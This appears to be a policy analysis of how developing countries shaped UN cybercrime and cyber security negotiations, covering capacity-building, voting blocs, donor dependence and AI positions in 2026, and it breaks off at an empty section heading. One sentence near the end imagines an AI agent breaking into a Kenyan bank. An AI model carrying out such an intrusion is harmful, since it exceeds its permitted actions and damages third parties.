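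The committee's next formal session is in January 2027. The General Assembly has told it to negotiate a protocol that could add more crimes, according to the UNODC, the UN crime office that serves as its secretariat. Russia has again proposed much of what it failed to get the first time, including extremism, along with a clause on the criminal use of AI. China wants to criminalize deliberately spreading false information with AI. Brazil has raised online violence against women and children. The European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom want proof that existing law leaves a gap before anyone adds an offence.

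Votes could matter more in this round than they did in 2024. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt a protocol, and only countries that have ratified the convention count as parties. A government that signs but never ratifies will have no vote on whether to extend the treaty to extremism or AI. Such a vote is still a long way off, because the convention has three parties and the Conference cannot consider a protocol until there are 60.

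## Whether more speakers means more influence: the UN cyber security talks

Unlike the cybercrime treaty talks, the UN cyber security talks require consensus for every report, so a proposal with 150 supporters fails if one state objects. Broad support might still help, since a lone objector has to defend its position in front of everyone else. The talks began in 2004 with 15 experts meeting in private, and since 2019 any UN member has been able to speak. If having more speakers gives developing countries more influence, the later reports should contain more of what those countries asked for.

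### One seat among fifteen

The Secretary-General appointed the first expert group on the basis of "equitable geographical distribution", according to a United Nations report. Its experts came from Belarus, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Jordan, Malaysia, Mali, Mexico, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eight of those countries, counting China, are middle-income on the World Bank's list for the 2026 fiscal year. In the second group, which met in 2009 and 2010, Estonia, Israel, Italy and Qatar replaced Jordan, Malaysia, Mali and Mexico (United Nations, 2010). That left five middle-income members, and South Africa was the only African member.

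The first group had more middle-income members but achieved less. It ended without a report, while the second group agreed on one. With only two groups to compare, this is weak evidence.

South Africa's expert could insist on a passage about capacity-building in the 2010 report because the other 14 experts could not issue the report without South Africa's agreement. As Makumane and Martynova explain in *Capacity-building* (2026), the passage acknowledged that capacity-building was vital to global security and that developing states needed help to protect critical infrastructure. The request was also easy to grant because acknowledging this need did not commit anyone to paying for the help.

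The 2013 report went further and gave the subject a whole section, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN GGE on Cybersecurity* suggests that some may have seen it as a "throw-away" to get agreement on the rest. The next group had experts from 20 states and a Brazilian chair, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Information Security Fact Sheet* (2015). Its report set out the 11 cyber norms and said that developing countries might not be able to carry them out until they had "adequate capacity". Developing countries have argued ever since that a government that wants others to follow the norms should help them do so.

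One seat was therefore enough to introduce a subject that has lasted more than fifteen years, but most states did not have the seat they needed to do this.

### Who spoke once the talks were open

UNIDIR's *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, published on 24 June 2026, is the most detailed study of the working group that met from 2021 to 2025. The study, edited by Dominioni and Persi Paoli, draws on 3,210 spoken interventions by states, 912 written statements, 198 working papers and more than 279 hours of recordings. The researchers sorted this material by subject, partly with AI tools, and checked their findings by hand. Four European governments and Microsoft support the UNIDIR programme that produced the study. UNIDIR also trained delegates during the talks, so it was partly judging its own work.

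*Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (2026), the editors' closing chapter, reports that between 71 and 92 states took the floor at each session. That is 37% to 48% of UN members, so more than half did not speak under their own name at any given session. The number of speakers rose only moderately over the 11 sessions. The most notable increase was among African states, with a surge from March 2023 onwards. Between 10 and 22 of Africa's 54 states spoke at each session. Women made 37% of the interventions at the first session and 55% at the sixth, which the editors partly credit to a fellowship that supports women diplomats.

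Fewer states spoke at the four sessions where delegates negotiated the wording of a report than at the seven general sessions. This weakens the case that the rise in speakers was a rise in influence, because the drafting sessions are where a state can change the text. Some small delegations may have had nobody to send, and others may have left the drafting to their regional group.

The count also leaves out states that speak through a group. In July 2026 the European Union made a statement for 37 states, which would count as one speaker at most. Nigeria often spoke for the whole African Group, so African states that did not speak may still have been represented. Counting speakers can also overstate the range of positions. Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Rwanda all endorsed the African Group's statement on capacity-building that month and then gave their own, which added three speakers but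 few new positions.

Speaker counts roughly measure who had a seat and spoke. To see whether speaking changed anything, one has to check whether particular requests appear in the reports. Makumane and Martynova do this for capacity-building, the subject on which developing countries asked for the most.

### India's portal

India wanted a UN website where governments could see what cyber security training and assistance was available and find a provider. Kenya, India and Singapore had made broadly similar suggestions during the working group's first year, such as a UN contact point or a calendar of training programmes, but the July 2022 report left them out.

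India proposed its portal in March 2023. New Zealand, the United States, Japan and Australia asked the group to keep the idea in the part of the report that described discussions, and out of the recommended next steps, until the portal's purpose was clearer. They did not ask the group to reject it. The July report therefore called for "continuing discussion".

India followed up in December with a detailed design, and the Philippines later suggested adding a catalogue where countries could look up help by need. In July 2024 the working group agreed to build the portal in stages, starting with the official website and information hub of the UN's future permanent forum. States could add other functions as modules. A ministry looking for someone to train its incident response team would find an information page at first, and perhaps some years later a tool to match it with a trainer.

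States never settled what the portal was for. Brazil and India wanted one place, run by the UN, where a poor country could find help without owing a donor anything. Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Samoa warned against duplicating platforms that already held thousands of documents. The final report of July 2025 can be read either way. A year later, South Africa told the permanent forum that it looked forward to the portal's "establishment", according to the UN transcript.

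### The voluntary fund

The proposed fund has made less progress. In 2023, Iran, Pakistan and Syria called for a UN fund or a well-financed permanent body for capacity-building, but few others joined them. The idea had reached the draft report by July 2024, but the European Union, the United States, Canada, Switzerland, New Zealand and Mexico were among those who thought it premature or wanted softer wording. States therefore asked UN officials to write a report on how a fund might work.

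Support for the fund was much broader in the last year of the talks. The African Group, Brazil, Egypt, Uruguay and Kiribati argued that developing countries needed it to take part equally. The United States, the European Union, Canada, France and Vanuatu doubted that it would add much to existing schemes. The UN was also short of cash, with $760 million in unpaid contributions at the end of 2024. The final report keeps the fund as a subject for further work and says it should avoid duplicating what others already do.

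Mexico and Vanuatu, both middle-income countries, had reservations, so the dispute was not simply between poor countries and rich ones. Supporters also disagreed about whose money to take. Nigeria, Argentina and Mauritius wanted companies and foundations to contribute, while Russia and Nicaragua feared that donors would use their money to sway recipient governments. Delegates had agreed that help should come "without conditions", but some thought this ruled out only political demands, while others thought it also prevented donors from requiring a country to carry out the norms.

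This confusion has continued since the working group ended. In July 2026 South Africa looked forward to discussions on how to develop the fund, and a few minutes later Malawi welcomed the fund's establishment.

### A group for capacity-building

Argentina, speaking for 15 states, made the most successful request. The states wanted the permanent forum to have a group that dealt only with capacity-building, so that it would not be an afterthought in meetings on other subjects. Makumane and Martynova date the proposal to early 2024, but the speech they cite is from the March 2025 session. India, Indonesia, Brazil, Iran, Laos and South Africa supported the proposal. The chair put it in a discussion paper, and the final report adopted it four months after the speech.

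States agreed quickly on a capacity-building group because nobody had to give much up. The forum was going to have working groups anyway, and this one came with no budget. States disagreed far more about the other groups. Russia and China wanted them to follow the established subjects of the talks, such as norms or international law. France, Germany and Canada preferred groups that would each take a practical problem and apply all of those subjects to it. Egypt and South Africa wanted some of each, including a place for legal questions. The final report created a single group for "specific challenges" alongside the one on capacity-building. South Africa therefore got the capacity-building group but no separate group on law.

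Keeping words out of a report was generally easier than putting them in, because every state had to agree to the text. In 2023 many states wanted to mention existing organisations such as the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which coordinates training outside the UN. Russia, Cuba and Iran objected that this would favour particular bodies, and the report refers only to "other existing portals". Cuba is a developing country under American sanctions, and its objection was as effective as an American one would have been. Pakistan, Cuba and Nicaragua also wanted the report to say that capacity-building should be "fair, equitable, and unconditionally available", but they couldn't get every state to agree.

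### Speaking often and getting results

Makumane and Martynova also counted how many times each delegation spoke on capacity-building over the four years. The table shows the totals for some delegations and what each asked for.

| Delegation | Times it spoke | What it asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 19 | A UN fund | Still under discussion when the talks ended |
| Argentina | 16 | A separate group on capacity-building (for 15 states) | Agreed in 2025 |
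| India | 13 | A UN portal for training and assistance | Agreed in 2024, in stages |
| Pakistan | 11 | Capacity-building to be "unconditionally available" | Left out in 2023 |
| United States | 11 | No commitment yet to a portal (2023) or a fund (2024) | No commitment in either year |
| Philippines | 9 | A catalogue of help by need | Agreed in 2024 |
| New Zealand | 5 | The same delays as the United States | The same |

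Speaking more often doesn't seem to have helped much. New Zealand got what it wanted on both points with five interventions, while Iran spoke almost four times as often and did not get the fund it wanted. These are only a few cases, and New Zealand had the easier task, since any state can delay a proposal when decisions require consensus. The United States and other donors also supported New Zealand's position.

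The successful requests from India, Argentina and the Philippines were all specific, and other states could accept them without paying or giving up control. India also kept returning with more detail, which takes someone who can design a database and follow the issue for several years. That is a form of technical capacity, though much less than a state would need to test a frontier model. Kenya spoke six times on capacity-building, and only three African states (Egypt, South Africa and Ghana) spoke ten times or more.

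### What a chair can do

Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador, chaired the working group for its whole term, and a UNIDIR paper credits him with doing much to make agreement possible. One of his methods was to send out questions before each session. Before the March 2023 meeting, he asked about partnerships between governments and companies, and delegates who had been arguing over whether outsiders should help with capacity-building began to discuss how outsiders could do so.

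He also split decisions into parts. For example, states could agree that a portal should exist without deciding whether it would replace other platforms or link to them. Splitting decisions produced agreements that a single decision would probably have prevented, but it is also why states are now arguing about what they agreed to.

In 2022 the chair ended a dispute over which companies, academics and campaign groups could attend, which had kept the group from adopting its programme of work. His compromise let any government continue to object to an organisation, but encouraged objectors to do so sparingly and to tell him their reasons if they were willing.

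A chair's influence doesn't necessarily help the chair's own country. In December 2024 Singapore's delegation, like Russia's and China's, favoured working groups that followed the established subjects. Gafoor, the chair, was from Singapore, but the final report he steered to consensus has a different arrangement. If he had pressed for Singapore's version, he would have risked losing the trust he needed to do the job.

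El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, has a harder job because the permanent forum started with less agreement on its procedures. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that at the organisational session in March 2026, Iran and Russia objected to the wording of one item on the draft agenda, and the European Union and Canada refused to change it. López negotiated between sessions and proposed an agenda for both 2026 and 2027, which states adopted without objection on 20 July.

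The chair has had less success in ending the quarrel over the four diplomats she appointed to run the thematic groups. On the afternoon of 20 July, China said that nobody had made such appointments without consensus since 1998. It also said that if she picked topics according to which had more support, she would turn consensus into "a certain kind of voting", according to the United Nations transcript. Germany replied that the appointments were the chair's to make. Brazil and South Korea welcomed them, and Kiribati asked for a quick settlement so that the groups could start on time. The appointments have stood, so a chair from a small middle-income country, backed by many other governments, has prevailed over two permanent members of the Security Council on this point.

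Under the forum's rules, one government can keep an organisation out of the formal sessions without publicly saying why, and López could not overrule it. Governments blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied, and Russia alone objected to 43. López told delegates that she had spoken to the eight governments that had objected and that none had changed its position (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026). Russia's delegate said the groups his country had blocked spread political accusations, and he complained that others had kept out Russian organisations.

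This matters more to states with few experts of their own. New Zealand's delegate said that a small, remote country depends on such meetings to hear from specialists, and Kiribati said that outside technical partners had helped to write its national cyber strategy. But EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) notes that the best-resourced organisations are mostly in Europe and North America, so admitting every organisation could give those regions an even larger share of the discussion.

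López can still give some organisations a chance to be heard. At the July session she gave time to the Kenya ICT Action Network and another accredited group, alongside Mexico and Mozambique. NAIIS, a Russian association that attended, called her wish to involve such groups in the thematic meetings "debatable" in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

### The permanent forum so far

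The Global Mechanism came out of two competing plans. On 12 December 2022 the General Assembly passed a French-led resolution for a conference to set up a permanent programme on cyber security, by 156 votes to 7. The same day it passed a Russian-led resolution that kept the question inside the working group, by 112 to 52. At least 75 states must have voted for both. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa were among those that then pressed for a single forum. Two parallel processes had already stretched smaller governments between 2019 and 2021.

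In July 2023 the working group agreed on a "single-track" permanent body, and the General Assembly approved the details in December 2025. A single body is probably the most valuable thing governments with small delegations got from the talks, though France and Russia also had reasons to avoid a split. The body's name, the "Global Mechanism", comes from neither side's proposal.

The forum works in five-year cycles. All states meet every year for the first four years, as do the two thematic groups, and a conference in the fifth year reviews how the arrangement is working. The chair changes every two years.

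At the first full session, from 20 to 24 July 2026, the debate on capacity-building drew 49 requests to speak. Most of the practical questions about the thematic groups remained unresolved. Germany and South Korea wanted the group on specific challenges to start with ransomware and attacks on critical infrastructure. China said states should either agree on the topics or let any country raise its own. Brazil and Kiribati worried that the groups' recommendations would not be acted on unless the forum set out how the full membership would consider them. In March, Brazil had suggested adding a short formal part to the groups' informal meetings so that the groups could take decisions.

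Kiribati's speech is a good guide to what a very small delegation needs. Kiribati asked for a few concrete results instead of a long list of topics, and said it could not accept meetings without online participation because its capital is so far from New York. The final report of 2025 had already made the thematic meetings hybrid. However, the UN treats hybrid meetings as informal, which is one reason the thematic groups can't make decisions themselves.

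Both groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. EU Cyber Direct points out that a delegation without enough staff to cover two groups, or without interpretation into its working language, is included only formally. It also expects a permanent forum to worsen such inequalities, because the same well-staffed delegations will gain experience with each cycle. Delay is another risk, because the new forum has no deadline for agreement, whereas the old working group had to agree on something before its mandate ran out.

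### Agenda, text and conduct

Developing countries' influence has been greatest over the agenda. Between 68% and 76% of states' interventions on each of the working group's other five subjects mentioned capacity-building, according to Makumane and Martynova. These figures come from a keyword search, which doesn't separate serious demands from polite references, but capacity-building now has one of the forum's two thematic groups. Rich states had little reason to resist, since many already ran training programmes. Developing countries have found it harder to influence the agenda on the major powers' use of cyber operations, which those powers would rather not discuss.

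Their influence on the text has been mixed, and more speakers may have helped in some cases. The proposal for a fund was a minority request in 2023, but in 2025 it had the backing of the whole African Group. That backing probably kept the proposal in the final report, but it did not produce a fund. Supporters of slow talks say that each agreement builds on the last one. The 2025 report supports this claim for institutions, since it adds a portal and a permanent forum to a directory of national contact points that states had already set up, but not for obligations. The 11 norms are still voluntary, and governments still disagree over whether to write new ones or carry out those they have.

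There is little sign of influence on how powerful states behave. Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, says states break some norms so routinely that people may lose confidence in the whole process. He cites the norms against tolerating attacks launched from one's own territory and against targeting another country's infrastructure, and thinks violations of both have grown worse since 2015. He can't show what would have happened without the norms, but nobody has produced good evidence that they restrained anyone.

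Devanny considers capacity-building the main practical achievement of two decades of cyber diplomacy. But much of it takes place through bilateral and regional programmes, so the UN talks deserve only part of the credit. He also says that the diplomats who negotiate the norms don't control the military and intelligence agencies that carry out cyber operations, and that those agencies defend their own interests inside government, so better wording might not change much. A Kenyan delegate who gets a sentence into a UN text has persuaded other countries' foreign ministries, which may have little say over what the agencies do.

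## Whether these states act together

The G77 has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the UN. If they all voted the same way, they could pass any General Assembly resolution, even one that needs a two-thirds majority. Being part of the group would then give a country with few specialists a great deal of influence. Developing countries have seldom used their numbers this way in the cyber talks. Many instead voted for both sides' rival proposals.

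### The fifty "digital deciders"

In October 2018 New America, a Washington think tank, published a study of the states it expected to settle the contest between an open internet and a state-controlled one. It called them digital deciders. The study's appendix, *Methodology and Description of Indicators*, explains how the researchers picked them from the UN's 193 members:

1. They set aside 27 states that Freedom House, an American group that rates civil liberties, called "Not Free" and that the Economist Intelligence Unit called authoritarian. They expected these states to favour government control.
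2. They set aside 37 states that Freedom House called "Free" and that belonged to the OECD or the European Union. They expected these to favour openness.
3. From the other 129 they dropped 79 that were among the least developed countries or had fewer than two million people.

That left 50 states, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The researchers then used 24 indicators, such as censorship, corruption and G20 membership, to estimate how influential each state was and how likely it was to side with the open camp.

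They dropped the 79 because such countries "generally do not sway major international debates". This choice excludes Barbados and Kiribati, and most of the Caribbean states that got half of the cybercrime treaty sessions moved to New York. Swaying debates also matters less in a vote, where Kiribati's vote counts as much as India's.

An early test came in November 2018, when a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on cybercrime by 85 to 55, with 29 abstentions. New America's *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018) counted 25 of the 50 deciders in favour and seven against. Brazil, India and Singapore voted yes despite their high scores. New America concluded that Russia, China and their allies were "slowly but surely winning over" the group. That conclusion looks hasty, because New America also warned that many foreign ministries lacked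 the staff to study such votes and tended to follow their usual diplomatic partners.

Another committee voted that month on rival American and Russian resolutions on cyber security. The roll calls in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018) show that 34 of the 50 deciders voted for both. Seven voted only for the American text, six only for the Russian one and three for neither.

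### How many states backed both sides

The American text of 2018 led to the last expert group, and the Russian text of that year led to the open working group. France and Russia proposed rival plans for a permanent forum in 2022 and submitted new texts in 2023.

All UN members can vote in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security. The table gives its votes in the order for, against and abstaining. The last column counts the states that appear in both lists of supporters. The later roll calls are in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2022) and *Progrès de l'informatique et des télécommunications et sécurité internationale* (2023, in French).

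| Year | American or French text | Russian text | States that backed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 139–11–18 | 109–45–16 | 81 |
| 2022 | 157–6–14 | 112–52–10 | 91 |
| 2023 | 158–10–12 | 112–52–11 | 88 |

The full Assembly approved all six texts, with similar totals where final counts are available. It passed the American text by 138 votes to 12 (United Nations, *Advancing responsible State behaviour in cyberspace in the context of international security*, 2018) and Russia's last text by 104 to 53 (United Nations, 2023).

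The 81 states that supported both the Russian and American texts in 2018 mattered much more to Russia than to the West. If they had all abstained on Russia's text, it would have lost by 28 votes to 45. The American text would still have passed without them, by 58 to 11. The same is true of the French and Russian texts in 2022 and 2023. Russia wrote the proposal that opened the cyber talks to every government, but the states that supported both sides gave it a majority.

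Forty-nine states, including India, Nigeria, South Africa, Mexico and Malaysia, voted for both texts in all three years. Brazil is not in this group because it abstained on the Russian text in 2018. Indonesia backed both texts that year but later abstained twice on the French proposal, and Kenya has no recorded vote in 2022.

### Why they did it

One reason to vote for both texts is to avoid offending anyone. E-International Relations argues that many developing countries stay out of the major powers' disputes over cyberspace so that they can buy technology from all of them. Mali and Niger fit this account. They voted for both texts in 2018 and 2022. By November 2023 both had military governments that had fallen out with France and so had little reason to avoid offending it, and they voted against the French text.

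But a government that only wanted to stay neutral could have abstained on both texts. Seven did so in 2018, including Rwanda, Senegal and Fiji, while 81 voted for both. Voting yes may please a sponsor more than abstaining does, so these counts don't rule out hedging, but they suggest that many states wanted what the resolutions offered.

The United Nations' *First Committee Approves 27 Texts* reports that Indonesia's delegate thought the two sets of talks could complement each other and that Singapore's saw no conflict between them. Russia had made its text easier to accept by removing language taken from a code of conduct it had drafted with its partners (Grigsby, *The United Nations Doubles Its Workload on Cyber Norms*). The French text of 2022 was also a compromise. France weakened it during consultations and tied its timetable to the working group's, so a state could support both texts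 without contradicting itself (Meyer, 2022, *Cyber Security at the UN General Assembly First Committee*).

Few of these states wanted two forums for their own sake. Bangladesh said in 2018 that the failure to agree on a single resolution should not become a precedent, and Malaysia said in 2022 that it would have preferred one document. Grigsby expected only the largest missions in New York to have enough staff to follow both sets of talks. Small states seem to have accepted the extra work because they would otherwise have lost one of the forums, possibly the only one they could join.

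It is also possible that some governments saw little difference between the texts or didn't look closely. For the larger states, the votes on single paragraphs of Russia's 2022 text are evidence against this. India voted against one paragraph and abstained on another, but voted for the text as a whole. Mexico abstained on all three disputed paragraphs and then voted for the whole. Colombia supported two of the three but abstained on the whole.

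Indifference is more plausible for some of the poorest countries, though it is hard to distinguish from a lack of staff. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea, Malawi, Samoa and Sierra Leone co-sponsored both texts in 2018, but only Guinea and Samoa have recorded votes for them. The Congolese delegation said afterwards that it had meant to vote for both. In 2022 ten states, five of them Caribbean, voted on Russia's text as a whole but not on the first of the disputed paragraphs. At the same meeting Micronesia complained, on behalf of six Pacific states, that small delegations had to "scramble to go from room to room" between competing meetings (the United Nations' *Approving 15 Texts, First Committee Spotlights Impact of Illicit Weapons Trade*).

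Roll-call votes don't show motives, and the 49 regular double supporters probably had several. The wish to keep every forum open explains the most, because it accounts for why states that could have abstained supported both sides, and for the complaints about duplication. Hedging better explains why some of the 49 later changed their votes.

### India, Brazil and South Africa

These three are on every list of swing states and belong to BRICS with Russia and China. Buchan and Devanny argue in *Cyber Diplomacy in the Middle Ground* that such labels hide how much the states differ and that each needs separate study, and the votes support this argument.

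| Vote | India | Brazil | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's text creating the open working group (2018) | For | Abstained | For |
| A paragraph on a "shared future for humankind" (2022) | Against | For | For |
| A paragraph noting that states might later write binding obligations (2022) | Abstained | For | For |
| The one paragraph of France's text put to a separate vote (2023) | For | For | Abstained |

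"Shared future" is a favourite phrase of Chinese diplomacy, so India's vote against that paragraph was probably about China and not about cyberspace.

Brazil is the most explicit about binding rules. According to EU Cyber Direct, it has supported a legally binding agreement in the medium to long term to stop cyberspace from becoming militarised. India's position is less clear. It told the working group that voluntary norms don't necessarily make states more predictable, but it also joined Iran, Cuba and Nigeria in proposing a new voluntary norm against offensive uses of the technology. South Africa voted for the paragraph on binding obligations, which mentioned them only as a possibility and didn't commit any state to a treaty.

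Brazil, India and South Africa have also handled international law differently. Brazil published its own legal views in a UN collection of national positions in 2021. *Strategic narratives and the multilateral governance of cyberspace* compares what India, Russia and the European Union said in the first working group and the early cybercrime sessions. It finds that India repeatedly asked for more discussion of how international law applies but avoided stating its own view. This left India free to side with either camp, but the study suggests that it also reduced India's influence on the negotiations. South Africa is covered by the African Union's common position and has asked for a place to discuss legal questions in the permanent forum.

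India holds that companies and civil society groups may advise but governments should decide. Even so, in 2021 it voted for the British amendment that stopped any single government from excluding such groups from the cybercrime talks, while South Africa abstained. Brazil has the most experience of sharing decisions with outsiders, because companies, academics and campaigners have sat beside officials on its internet steering committee since 1995.

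Brazil and India both call themselves bridge-builders between the two camps. To fill that role they have to be acceptable to both camps, which gives each country a reason to avoid leading a bloc of developing countries against either camp. Claiming the same role also makes them rivals.

### Where regional groups held together

African states have come closest to acting as a bloc. In January 2024 the African Union's Peace and Security Council adopted a common position, on behalf of 55 member states, on how international law applies in cyberspace. Under it, a state breaks the law if it enters computer systems on another state's territory without permission, however small the damage. This is stricter than Britain's view that sovereignty alone creates no such rule. Agreeing on the position required lawyers and diplomats, but no ability to detect intrusions. Most African governments would have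 struggled to produce a legal position of their own, so they gained a great deal by writing one together.

African states agreed on the law but not on the future of the talks. In November 2023, most of them voted for France's proposal for a permanent forum, but Burundi, Mali and Niger voted against it and four others abstained.

The 14 members of the Caribbean Community acted together in 2021 to bring cybercrime sessions to New York, but split over Brazil's two-thirds rule and the British amendment on outside groups. In the security talks, eight members voted for Russia's text in 2018 and three abstained. In 2022, all 12 that voted supported both the French and the Russian texts. Similarly, six Pacific states complained together about overlapping meetings, but United Nations records from 2022 show that they did not vote together on Russia's text. Samoa voted for it, the Marshall Islands voted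 against it, Papua New Guinea abstained, and the other three have no recorded vote.

Southeast Asia was more divided. In 2022, six of the ten members of ASEAN, the regional association, abstained on the French text, including Indonesia, the Philippines and Viet Nam. The other four, Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Myanmar, voted for it. A year later the Philippines and Viet Nam voted for it too.

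The G77 has managed to speak for its members on development. In a joint submission to the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework for digital cooperation, it asked for fair rules on moving data across borders and a larger role for governments, E-International Relations reports. Its members could agree partly because they did not have to choose between Washington and Moscow. States can agree on meeting venues and the need for training for the same reason. The main exception is the African position on sovereignty, which would restrict spying by every major power.

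### What governments wanted on AI in September 2026

AI was a prominent subject when leaders met at the UN in September 2026. The table shows what some of them said, according to Jahangir and Hendrix, alongside how their countries voted in 2022 on whether to note possible binding obligations for cyberspace.

| Country | 2022 vote on the cyber paragraph | What it wanted on AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
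| Türkiye | Against | A UN convention, which President Erdoğan called "long overdue" |
| India | Abstained | Each country free to develop and deploy its own models |
| Argentina | For | No early regulation; limited liability for companies that use AI agents |
| Nigeria | For | More attention to AI's benefits for health, schools and farming |
| South Africa | For | An African role in the rules, and more processing of minerals at home |
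| DR Congo | Not recorded | The UN dialogue on AI and a fund for capacity-building |
| Bangladesh | For | Technology transfer, training and affordable access |

A state's record on cyber is evidently a poor guide to its position on AI. In 2022 Türkiye voted with its NATO allies against a Russian text on cyber, opposing even a mention of future binding rules, but it now wants a treaty on AI. Argentina has moved the other way. It cast its 2022 vote under a left-leaning government, but in 2026 President Milei told the Assembly that state control over innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". India has changed least and still prefers not to commit itself.

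Türkiye and Argentina could hardly support the same text, since a convention would have to oblige governments to regulate something. India might accept a convention that exempted its own models, but it would have the most control over those models. Nigeria's objection is different. Vice President Shettima acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war but complained that fear of it might hold back development. His government could probably accept safety rules that came with access to the technology. Pakistan has similarly offered to discuss slowing frontier AI if nobody uses this to restrict access.

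South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both argued that countries with important minerals should get more from AI. The Congolese prime minister named cobalt, and her country mines most of the world's supply. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, so an export ban would hurt carmakers long before it affected a frontier developer. Each country also bargains with its own minerals, so Kenya and Bangladesh would gain nothing from a deal in which Congo exchanged cobalt for data centres unless Congo chose to bargain for them too.

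Jahangir and Hendrix chose 11 governments, which did not include Brazil, Indonesia or Kenya, so the full range of views may be wider. Both rich and poor countries signed a declaration in support of multilateralism that month, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Barbados, Canada and Australia, as did the European Union. The declaration was about reforming the UN and not specifically about AI.

Two demands recur in the speeches. One is for access to the technology and help in using it. The leaders of Bangladesh and Congo warned in almost the same words that the digital divide must not become a divide in AI. The other demand, made by both Barbados and South Africa, is for a part in writing the rules. Neither demand covers how strict the rules should be. A proposal to train model testers in developing countries would therefore probably attract a large majority at the UN, while a proposal to limit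 what AI developers may build would split the same states. A government can also get training and access for itself from Washington, Beijing or a company, so each has a reason to make its own deal before the group agrees on anything.

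## How dependence on major powers limits choices

A government that wants training, computing power or help with an investigation can usually get it faster from a major power than from a bloc of 134 developing countries. It is less clear that the government must then side with that power. In the cyber talks, poorer states depended on others for money, electronic evidence, equipment, and intelligence about who had attacked them. Money can come from many donors, but the evidence in a criminal case may exist only in one company's records in one country.

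### Money for delegates and training

The best-known scheme for delegates is the Women in Cyber Fellowship. Since 2020 it has trained several dozen women diplomats, mostly from developing countries, and paid for them to attend the UN cyber talks in New York. Its donors have been Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

For a country whose ministry has two people working on cyber security, a donor-funded trip can determine whether it speaks at all. A donor could exploit that by teaching its own view of the issues, or by ending support for governments that vote against its wishes. There is little sign of either, but the evidence is thin. Makumane and Martynova record that Botswana, Chile, Colombia, North Macedonia and the Philippines praised the fellowship at the March 2023 session, but so did Canada and Britain, which were paying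 for it. The rise in women's share of interventions is also weak evidence, because the count includes women from rich countries' delegations and doesn't show what any of the women argued for.

The Philippines shows how hard it is to detect an effect. In November 2022 it abstained on the French plan for a permanent cyber forum, which Western donors supported, and a year later it voted for the plan. It had praised the fellowship between the two votes, but its relations with China had also worsened over the South China Sea. Either of these, or something else, could explain the change.

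American money has since become scarcer. The Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, in July 2025. Basu (2026) reports in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that the administration also cut the State Department's budget and staff for cyber diplomacy, and that at the start of 2026 it left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which coordinates training. Pavlova and colleagues add that Washington has stopped funding several cyber training schemes and that many other donors are spending less.

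A country that loses an American trainer is still dependent, because it has to find another donor or go without. Pavlova and colleagues think Russia and China could step in to provide the technical help promised under the cybercrime treaty. Brazil, Malaysia, Colombia, Chile and Laos are other possible sources, since all five told the UN working group that they were helping other countries as well as receiving help.

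### Evidence on American servers

If Kenyan police trace a fraud to an email account with an American company, American law generally bars the company from handing the messages directly to a foreign government. Kenya has to send a request to the US Justice Department, which has to persuade an American judge to issue a warrant. A treaty can oblige the United States to deal with such requests. Without one, the United States may still help, but it doesn't have to.

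Pavlova and colleagues say that the United States and a handful of Western-aligned states have jurisdiction over most of the electronic evidence that virtually every country needs. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible because so much of the world uses American email, social media and cloud services.

The United States has not signed the UN cybercrime treaty, so Kenya could not use it for this request even if Kenya joined. As a member, Kenya could ask Viet Nam or Qatar for evidence once the treaty takes effect. That would help with a scam run from Southeast Asia, for example, though the suspects may also have used American email. The older Budapest Convention is more useful here because the United States is one of its more than 80 parties. Brazil and Nigeria also belong to it, while India has stayed out and relies on a bilateral treaty with Washington.

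This dependence probably gave Western governments more influence in the treaty talks than their votes did. Brazil had warned against a treaty with too little support to be useful, and a treaty without the countries that hold the evidence would have fit that description. Negotiators therefore had good reason to keep the United States in the talks. It stayed, helped defeat much of Russia's draft, and then did not sign the treaty. The states that had accommodated it got a narrower treaty but no new way to obtain American evidence.

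AI could create the same problem. If an American developer's AI agent broke into a Kenyan bank, investigators would need the developer's logs, which would probably also be in the United States.

### Equipment and cloud services

Chinese companies such as Huawei supply important parts of the networks that AI runs on in several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. Their products are often cheaper and easier to install than Western ones. Basu argues that this reliance gives Beijing control over how countries use the technology and which technical standards they adopt. He also mentions allegations that China has used the equipment to spy.

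The African Union is the best-known example. In 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that computers in its headquarters, which China had built, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. China denied the report, and the following year the African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei. But in 2024 the African Union adopted its strict common position on sovereignty in cyberspace. Reliance on Chinese equipment did not stop its members from adopting a legal position that would restrict Chinese spying, but it may have made them less willing to accuse China by name.

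American suppliers can create the same kind of dependence. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned Indian oil refiner, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. India had not imposed the sanctions, and it has far more technical capacity than most middle-income countries.

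At the UN cyber talks in 2023, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria asked for a ban on coercive measures such as blocking a country's internet addresses or removing its apps from online stores. All four were under American sanctions, so fear of losing access to online services explains their position better than loyalty to Russia does.

### Knowing who carried out an attack

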